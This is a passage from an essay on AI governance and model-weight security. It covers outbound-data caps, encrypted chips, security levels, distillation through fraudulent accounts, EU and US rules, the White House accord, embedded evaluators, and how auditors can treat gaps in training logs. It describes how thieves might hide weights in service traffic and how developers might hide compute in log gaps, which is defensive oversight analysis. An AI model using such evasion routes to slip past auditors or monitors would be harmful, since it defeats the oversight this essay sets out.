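Large models are easier to guard because of their size. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up 2 terabytes, which would take about 44 hours to send at 100 megabits per second. The operator can measure and cap the data leaving a building, no matter what a thief does to the software inside.

*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) notes that if only 10 gigabytes (GB) leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB over the network. This limit holds whether or not anyone recognises the attack. A meter on the outgoing cable is probably the closest thing in weight security to a temperature logger, since it continuously measures outgoing data, which a network thief cannot avoid sending.

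But a model has to send answers to its users, and a thief could try to hide weights among those answers. Suppose a service sends 4 MB of text a second, or about 346 GB a day, and a thief uses 1% of that.

| Model | File size | Time at 100 megabits per second | Time using 1% of the service's traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion weights, two bytes each | 2 TB | 44 hours | 579 days |
| 1 trillion weights, four bits each | 500 GB | 11 hours | 145 days |
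| 70 billion weights, two bytes each | 140 GB | 3.1 hours | 41 days |
| 70 billion weights, four bits each | 35 GB | 47 minutes | 10 days |
| 7 billion weights, four bits each | 3.5 GB | 4.7 minutes | 1 day |

After 579 days, the developer would probably have replaced the largest model with a better one. A thief could copy out the smallest in a day, and no upload cap loose enough for the service's users would prevent it. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft set of rules for protecting advanced models from governments, say that caps work only if the model is much larger than the outputs it has to send. Compression also helps the thief, but *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) still calls upload limits one of the most straightforward and effective defences, and also suggests limiting transfers between machines inside the data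 centre.

Defenders can use compression too, because text usually shrinks more than weights do. If the service compressed its answers to a quarter of their size, the operator could cut the cap to a quarter as well, and each theft in the last column would take four times as long. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests that the most capable models could send only very short answers to a weaker model, which would write the full text for the user.

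*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) takes another approach, combining limits on outgoing data with tests of whether the model produced the text being sent. It also recommends releasing a message only if it matches an incoming request. A thief inside the building would then need an accomplice posing as a customer, whose identity the company could check.

Neither meters nor custody logs prevent someone from learning from a model's answers. Sharif cites an incident disclosed in February 2026 in which three AI laboratories used over 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges to extract a leading model's abilities. At 4 KB per answer, the total would be about 64 GB, roughly 3% of a 2 TB weights file. The laboratories did not need the file itself, so a custody log would correctly show that it had not moved.

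A network meter also does not detect weights carried out on a hard drive. A 2 TB drive fits in a pocket, so the operator needs searches, locked server cages or encryption to make the cap worthwhile.

### Making a hidden copy less useful

No log can prove that a file has no other copies, but a developer can make undeclared copies harder to create and use. Keeping the weights at only a few sites limits where they could leak from. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes keeping weights inside one closely watched data centre as promising, because an auditor could then monitor every copy in use.

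Encryption can let an auditor count chips instead of files. Suppose the key to a model exists only inside 5,000 approved chips, which decrypt the weights internally and never release the key. A stolen file would be useless on other machines. The auditor still could not count the copies of the file, but could count the chips able to run it, because a chip, like a vial, is in only one place at a time.

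This depends on the chips keeping the key secret. One extracted key could decrypt every encrypted copy, including copies a thief had stored for years. Thiergart and colleagues want weights to be decrypted only inside the chip, but say today's products do not meet their requirements. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, for example, depend on the server's main processor for part of their protection, and makers of commercial chips do not claim that their products withstand physical attacks.

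If two people must approve each access, one bribed or careless employee cannot grant it alone. Thiergart and colleagues would also require two authorised people to be present in the rooms that house the weights. Each secure area for weights would be in one building, with hardware limits on outgoing data and no direct network link to other such areas. Larger transfers would have to travel on encrypted drives, so they would resemble a physical shipment, with a package, a courier and a signature on delivery.

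These rules would be hard to combine with current business practice. The secure network would have no outside connections, so a developer could use the model there for its own research but could not offer it to the public. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the rules might also make it infeasible to train one model across several distant sites.

Even then, outsiders would have to confirm that the arrangement was real. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists problems that researchers still have to solve, including how to confirm the location of models and data that the operator may be trying to hide.

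### How well developers protect weights

The usual scale for weight security comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report for the research organisation RAND by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. The report identified 38 distinct attack methods and defined five security levels, according to a summary of the same name by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. The highest level is meant to withstand attacks by the most capable governments. Thiergart and colleagues describe the opponent at that level as equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion.

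In May 2025, Anthropic introduced two-person authorisation and caps on outgoing data to help protect against attackers without government backing. Its February 2026 risk report lists ten controls, including limits on where employees can store weights, hourly logins for privileged accounts and central logging with automatic alerts. The report excludes governments and "sophisticated insiders" from the attackers these controls are meant to stop. It defines sophisticated insiders as people who have, or can request, access to systems that process weights. A custody log would name these same people, so it could be an accurate list of those best placed to steal the model.

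The August report kept both exclusions and said that no leading developer could yet stop such attackers. According to the blog summary, Anthropic expects the problem to get harder as it uses more computing providers, whose security varies, and as AI makes attackers more capable. Attackers also have more reason to steal weights as the company blocks other ways of obtaining a model's abilities, such as fake customer accounts.

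On 5 December 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that security assessments had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or below level 3. That level may be enough against criminals but not against skilled government hackers. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports Anthropic's objection that RAND made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. The objection is a reasonable challenge to the exact level, but Anthropic's own exclusion of government attackers supports the main finding.

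*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends RAND's earlier framework to the methods for building models. It identifies 44 ways to attack these methods and proposes five security levels. A company can keep weights on a few guarded servers, but its methods are in documents, code and employees' heads, and RAND notes that they can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen. A perfect custody log for the weights would not stop a rival that learned the methods and trained its own model.

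### Openly released weights

Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and custody ends there. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026) reports that China has embraced such models. The log can record the date of publication, the hash and perhaps the number of downloads, but not what happens to the copies. People also convert and republish them. The 198 repositories that Liu and Tsai examined came from 61 publishers, many of which had not trained the original models.

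The record of how the model was made is still useful after the developer publishes the weights. A hospital that downloads them can check the developer's signature, and an auditor can compare the file with the final checkpoint in the training log. A cap on outgoing data no longer protects the weights, because they are already public.

A published model also cannot be recalled. South Korea's government could recall influenza vaccine because it knew where the doses had gone. A developer that finds a dangerous fault in a published model can release a corrected version and ask people to stop using the old one, but it has no list of everyone who has a copy and no way to make them delete it.

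## Who would require an AI record, inspect it and act on it?

Laws in the European Union and California already apply to AI developers, and a New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Six companies also signed an accord at the White House in September 2026. None of these requires developers to log a training run as it happens. Most call for documents, which describe a run afterwards, or public statements, which outsiders may be unable to check.

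| Text | Compute threshold | What developers must produce | Type of evidence | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | About 10²³ FLOP; more duties above 10²⁵ | Technical file, incident reports | Documents | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU code of practice | As in the Act | Standard form, risk reports, list of places that store weights | Documents and an inventory | None of its own |
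| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Safety framework, model reports, incident reports | Mostly public statements | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ FLOP | Safety framework, incident reports | Mostly public statements | $1 million, then $3 million |
| White House accord | None | Internal controls and outside assessments | Left to the companies | None |

### Laws in Europe and the United States

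The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, to keep technical documentation and give it to the European Commission's AI Office on request. The documentation must cover the origin of the training data, the compute used and the training time. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk. Its developer must also notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, report serious incidents and protect the weights.

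Developers can estimate the compute figure. The Commission's guidelines from July 2025 let them multiply the number of chips by the chips' top speed, the running time and the share of that speed they achieved. The Commission accepts a result that the developer believes is accurate to within 30%. For the run of 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the first section, that margin is 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, enough to hide a second run above the threshold. A 30% margin is reasonable for deciding which rules apply to a model, but too wide for an auditor who wants to account for everything the chips did.

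The EU AI Act requires automatic logs for AI systems in high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants. Those logs record what a system does in operation, so they would not help an auditor check how the developer trained the model.

Developers can use the EU's voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Signatories fill in a standard form about each model, keep old versions of the form until ten years after the model goes on the market, and protect the information from unintended changes. The code does not require them to leave a hash with an outsider, although doing so would also expose deliberate changes. Its safety and security chapter comes closer to a custody log, because it calls for developers to keep a secure internal registry of every device and location that stores the weights of an unreleased high-risk model.

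California's law, SB 53, requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP to publish a report with each new model. Those with annual revenue over $500 million must also publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks and secure unreleased weights. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. They may redact trade secrets from what they publish, but they must describe and justify the redactions where possible and keep the unredacted text for five years. This duty to keep records covers the published documents but not the training logs behind them.

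Amendments brought New York's RAISE Act close to California's law, and it now uses the same compute and revenue thresholds. It allows 72 hours for reporting an incident and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

The example run is above the European threshold but would need two and a half times as much compute to reach the American ones. A developer could therefore be required to give the Commission a technical file on a model that neither state's law covers.

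### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the Trump administration's term for AI, has fewer than 400 words, according to New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026). The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives most of the text, which sets out four layers of control:

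1. The company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, and makes sure they do not break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
3. An external auditor or evaluator checks it independently.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The text does not mention logs. Without some record of the monitoring, an auditor can hardly tell whether it works. The companies will therefore have to produce records, but they can choose which ones.

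Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The signatories wrote, however, that it may make sense to turn the steps into law later.

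The accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to set minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have the board committee meet by then, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. An auditor who starts on time may therefore have no minimum standards to audit against for a month. The auditors also have no deadline for finishing, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

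### Evaluators inside the companies

Some outsiders already work inside AI companies. In October 2026, Anthropic gave a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, access similar to an employee's. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic supplies the six METR employees with equipment and workspace.

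Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, emphasises that the company cannot veto METR's conclusions. Anthropic can still remove much of the evidence for them, as it did with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

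METR had the right to disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. But much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers cannot check whether METR chose the right one. A vaccine buyer would be in a similar position if an inspector approved a shipment but the manufacturer had blacked out most of the temperature readings.

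Access to private material allowed METR to disagree with Anthropic. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR received a private version of the August report and other unpublished data. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

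OpenAI announced its own programme in November 2026, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Its four assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each work within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay matters most when a finding concerns a model OpenAI is about to release.

Neither company appears to have given its evaluators training logs, or hashes of them, to keep. An evaluator who reads a log on the company's computer has to rely on the company to preserve it. If a dispute arose two years later, the evaluator could produce its own published report, but perhaps not the log behind it. To fill this gap without disclosing confidential information, Anthropic could give METR a cryptographic commitment to each week's log at the end of that week, and METR could store it on its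 own server. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, asks whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. The answer depends partly on whether outsiders can later confirm that the company showed them an unaltered record.

### Who accredits the auditor, and who pays?

A laboratory that calibrates loggers can obtain accreditation from a body that checks its competence. Medicines inspectors work for the state. An AI company looking for an auditor by 31 December has no comparable list of accredited auditors to choose from.

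Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that the accord has a critical gap because it does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire a firm that helped design the controls being examined, or agree a scope that excludes the largest risks, and still say it had an independent assessment. Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of business relationships and independent review of assessors' work.

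Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments, so strict entry rules would probably help the company against less established competitors. Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, another audit firm, has a similar interest. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), Sullivan argues that a credible market protects the public and also protects careful auditors from rivals who undercut them. They are right that the accord's published text contains no such definitions, but their commercial interest is a reason for somebody other than audit firms to write the rules.

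Existing accreditation covers only part of the work. A 2025 international standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for firms that certify how companies manage AI. These firms can check that a developer has a procedure for keeping training logs, but replaying part of a training run or recognising hidden training in a power record takes different skills. Desai says that neither technical evaluators nor traditional auditors are automatically qualified to assess every aspect of an AI system.

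The company under examination usually pays for the work. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, describes how Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic, while saying that pooled or government funding would be better. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each firm expects to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years. No standards yet exist for what such evaluators may see or how they should report it.

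Anthropic says independent evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. That removes one conflict of interest, but an evaluator could still fear losing a large customer. Accenture also helps businesses adopt AI, so it has a commercial interest in those businesses trusting the technology.

A pooled fund could make auditors less dependent on the developers they audit. Suppose six developers each paid $50 million a year into a fund, and a public body used it to assign auditors for three-year terms. An auditor who wrote a harsh report would keep the contract, because the developer could not end it. The developers could still jointly press for a smaller fund, so a law would have to fix the fee.

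### The cloud provider's position

Besides the developer, a cloud provider may be the only company with a record of a training run. It knows which chips it rented out and for how long. Its bill is in one respect better evidence than the developer's log, because the provider and the developer have opposite financial interests in how many chip-hours are billed.

Suppose the developer's log shows 25 million chip-hours and the provider billed for 28.8 million. At the rate in the first section's example, each chip-hour is 1.44 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the 3.8 million chip-hours missing from the log could account for about 5.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An auditor with only the developer's log would not know about the discrepancy.

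But the provider also depends on the developer. It supplies the chips, hosts the finished model and may earn money each time someone uses it. It may also own part of the developer. By the end of 2025, Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic, and Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI. If a provider owned 15% of a developer and a scandal reduced the developer's value by $20 billion, the provider would lose $3 billion on its shares, far more than it might gain by correcting a bill.

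Stan (2026) reports in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* that Amazon and Microsoft did not sign the White House accord, although Amazon's founder and Microsoft's chief executive attended the lunch where the companies agreed to it. An auditor for Anthropic or OpenAI would therefore need a contract to obtain records from Amazon or Microsoft. Google signed, but it develops models as well as renting out computers, so it is both the host and the developer of its own models.

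The provider's usage records would be better evidence if it sent them directly to the auditor each month, before the provider or the developer knew which period the auditor would examine. The provider should also have to keep the records for a fixed time after the developer stops being a customer. If the provider owns a stake in the developer or is the developer, the auditor needs a separate power meter or network tap.

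### Powers behind the record

A cold-chain record has consequences because somebody can stop the goods from moving. AI regulators have weaker or less tested powers.

| Power | Medicines | Advanced AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to operate | Distributors need an authorisation, which the regulator can suspend | None of the five texts requires a licence to train a model |
| Inspection | National inspectors visit and read the records | The Commission can demand documents and evaluate models; embedded evaluators work by agreement |
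| Quarantine | The recipient holds a doubtful shipment until someone has investigated | The developer usually decides whether to wait |
| Recall | Regulators can order it | The Commission can order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model |

The Commission has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can appoint independent experts and request access to source code. In principle, it could act against a risky model much as the South Korean government acted against doubtful influenza vaccine, except where people have already downloaded the weights.

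The American state laws rely mainly on financial penalties. If the 28.8 million chip-hours in the example cost $2 each, the run costs $57.6 million. California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is less than 2% of that. It would do little to deter a developer that expected to profit from hiding something, though bad publicity might cost the developer more than the penalty.

Embedded evaluators can publish their findings, which may influence investors or lawmakers, but they cannot hold back a release. When METR thought Anthropic's July models might have crossed the company's threshold, no outside authority had to decide who was right. Under the accord, such a finding would go to a committee of the company's board, whose members may be independent of the managers but still owe duties to the company.

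### Missing entries

Rules for handling problems need to exist before the first problem occurs. Otherwise, the developer and auditor will argue about the procedure as well as the facts. The sequence below is a proposal based on the cold-chain cases and the methods in earlier sections.

When an entry is missing, the auditor should first calculate how much computation the gap could hide. The example cluster of 20,000 chips performs 8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP a second, so a six-hour gap could hide about 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP, less than 2% of a run at the European threshold. The auditor should ask for an explanation of even one such gap, and should keep a running total because 58 of them could hide a whole run.

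A rule that treated every gap in the record as a violation would not work. Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on up to 16,384 chips, mostly because of faulty hardware. At the same rate per chip, the example cluster would stop about 850 times in 90 days.

A dishonest developer could report each of these interruptions as half an hour longer than it was and use the extra time for secret training. It would gain about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than the European threshold. The number of interruptions would still look normal, so the auditor should compare the total time lost with the power record.

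If the power meter confirms that the chips were idle, the auditor can close the case. If it shows heavy use, or if the meter failed at the same time, the developer should have a few days to produce other evidence, such as the cloud provider's usage data. If the developer doesn't, the auditor should count the gap as undeclared training. Without such a rule, a developer would be better off deleting a bad record than explaining it.

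### Failed checks

A failed check means an entry exists but does not match the auditor's own result. In the earlier example of 3,000 checks with about three false alarms, an honest developer would have six or more failures in about 8% of audits, so six failures justify further investigation but not an accusation. Twelve or more would occur by chance in about one audit in 14,000.

If false alarms are random, an honest entry that has failed once has a 0.1% chance of failing again on a different chip. An entry that fails every time is probably wrong, but that does not prove anyone cheated. A damaged checkpoint would also fail every time, just as a badly calibrated thermometer repeats the same wrong reading.

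To tell a fault from cheating, the auditor has to look at the pattern and at who benefits:

- Hardware faults should occur at similar rates whether or not an inspection is due. Failures that stop just before each visit are suspicious.
- A fault may make a run appear larger or smaller. If every error lowers the compute total, somebody may be adjusting it.
- A broken sensor should not also change the cloud provider's bill. Several independent records that go wrong together need a common cause, such as a power cut.
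- An engineer who reports a fault before the auditor finds it has less to hide, although a clever cheat could report small faults to gain trust.

None of these signs is conclusive. An auditor can also interview staff and examine access logs for shared accounts like those at the Hungarian wholesaler. During the investigation, the developer should not release any model that depends on the disputed part of the run. This would be like quarantining a vaccine shipment.

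### Confirmed breaches

Suppose the replays, the power record and the cloud bill all indicate an undeclared run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The auditor should first have the developer and the cloud provider preserve their logs and checkpoints, with hashes of these files stored outside both companies. It should then use the custody log to find every declared copy of the resulting weights and every model derived from them.

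Quarantine is harder for a model than for a vaccine. Nobody can use a vial in a locked refrigerator, but a developer can keep using an unreleased model for its own research. An order to hold the model would have to cover internal use as well as sales. The cloud provider could help enforce the order by blocking the programs that load the weights, or the developer could hand over the decryption key.

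If customers already rely on the model, an immediate shutdown could harm them. South Korea had to relax its temperature-recorder rules for insulin after supplies became unstable. A regulator could instead immediately bar new customers, give existing ones a month to switch, and shorten that period if the model is dangerous.

The auditor should establish the facts, and a public authority that the developer does not pay should choose the remedy, with a right of appeal. Penalties could rise for repeated breaches, as they do under South Korea's recorder rules. They should also be lower for a developer that reports its own breach early, since otherwise it has an incentive to wait and see whether anyone notices.

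### Cost and trade secrets

Developers can object that all this costs too much. Writing and hashing a log costs little, but replaying 1% of the example run would cost $576,000 at $2 a chip-hour, plus the auditor's salaries and equipment. A company that has just spent $57.6 million on the run can afford that. It would be a serious burden for a small developer, and Desai warns that expensive audits could shut smaller firms out. A compute threshold exempts most of them, which is a good reason to keep one even though compute is a poor measure of danger.

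Trade secrets are a stronger objection. Anthropic says compute and training information is too commercially sensitive to share publicly, and this is the information a training record contains. It described its redactions from METR's assessment as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." That is a safety concern as well as a commercial one, because publishing a better training method could help less careful companies catch up.

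Commitments and on-site checks solve part of the problem, but a developer could still use secrecy to hide embarrassing figures as well as valuable ones. A second auditor, whom the developer did not choose, could review each redaction and report how many it considered unnecessary. If the developer has to keep its exact compute total secret, the auditor can still publish whether the total exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP.
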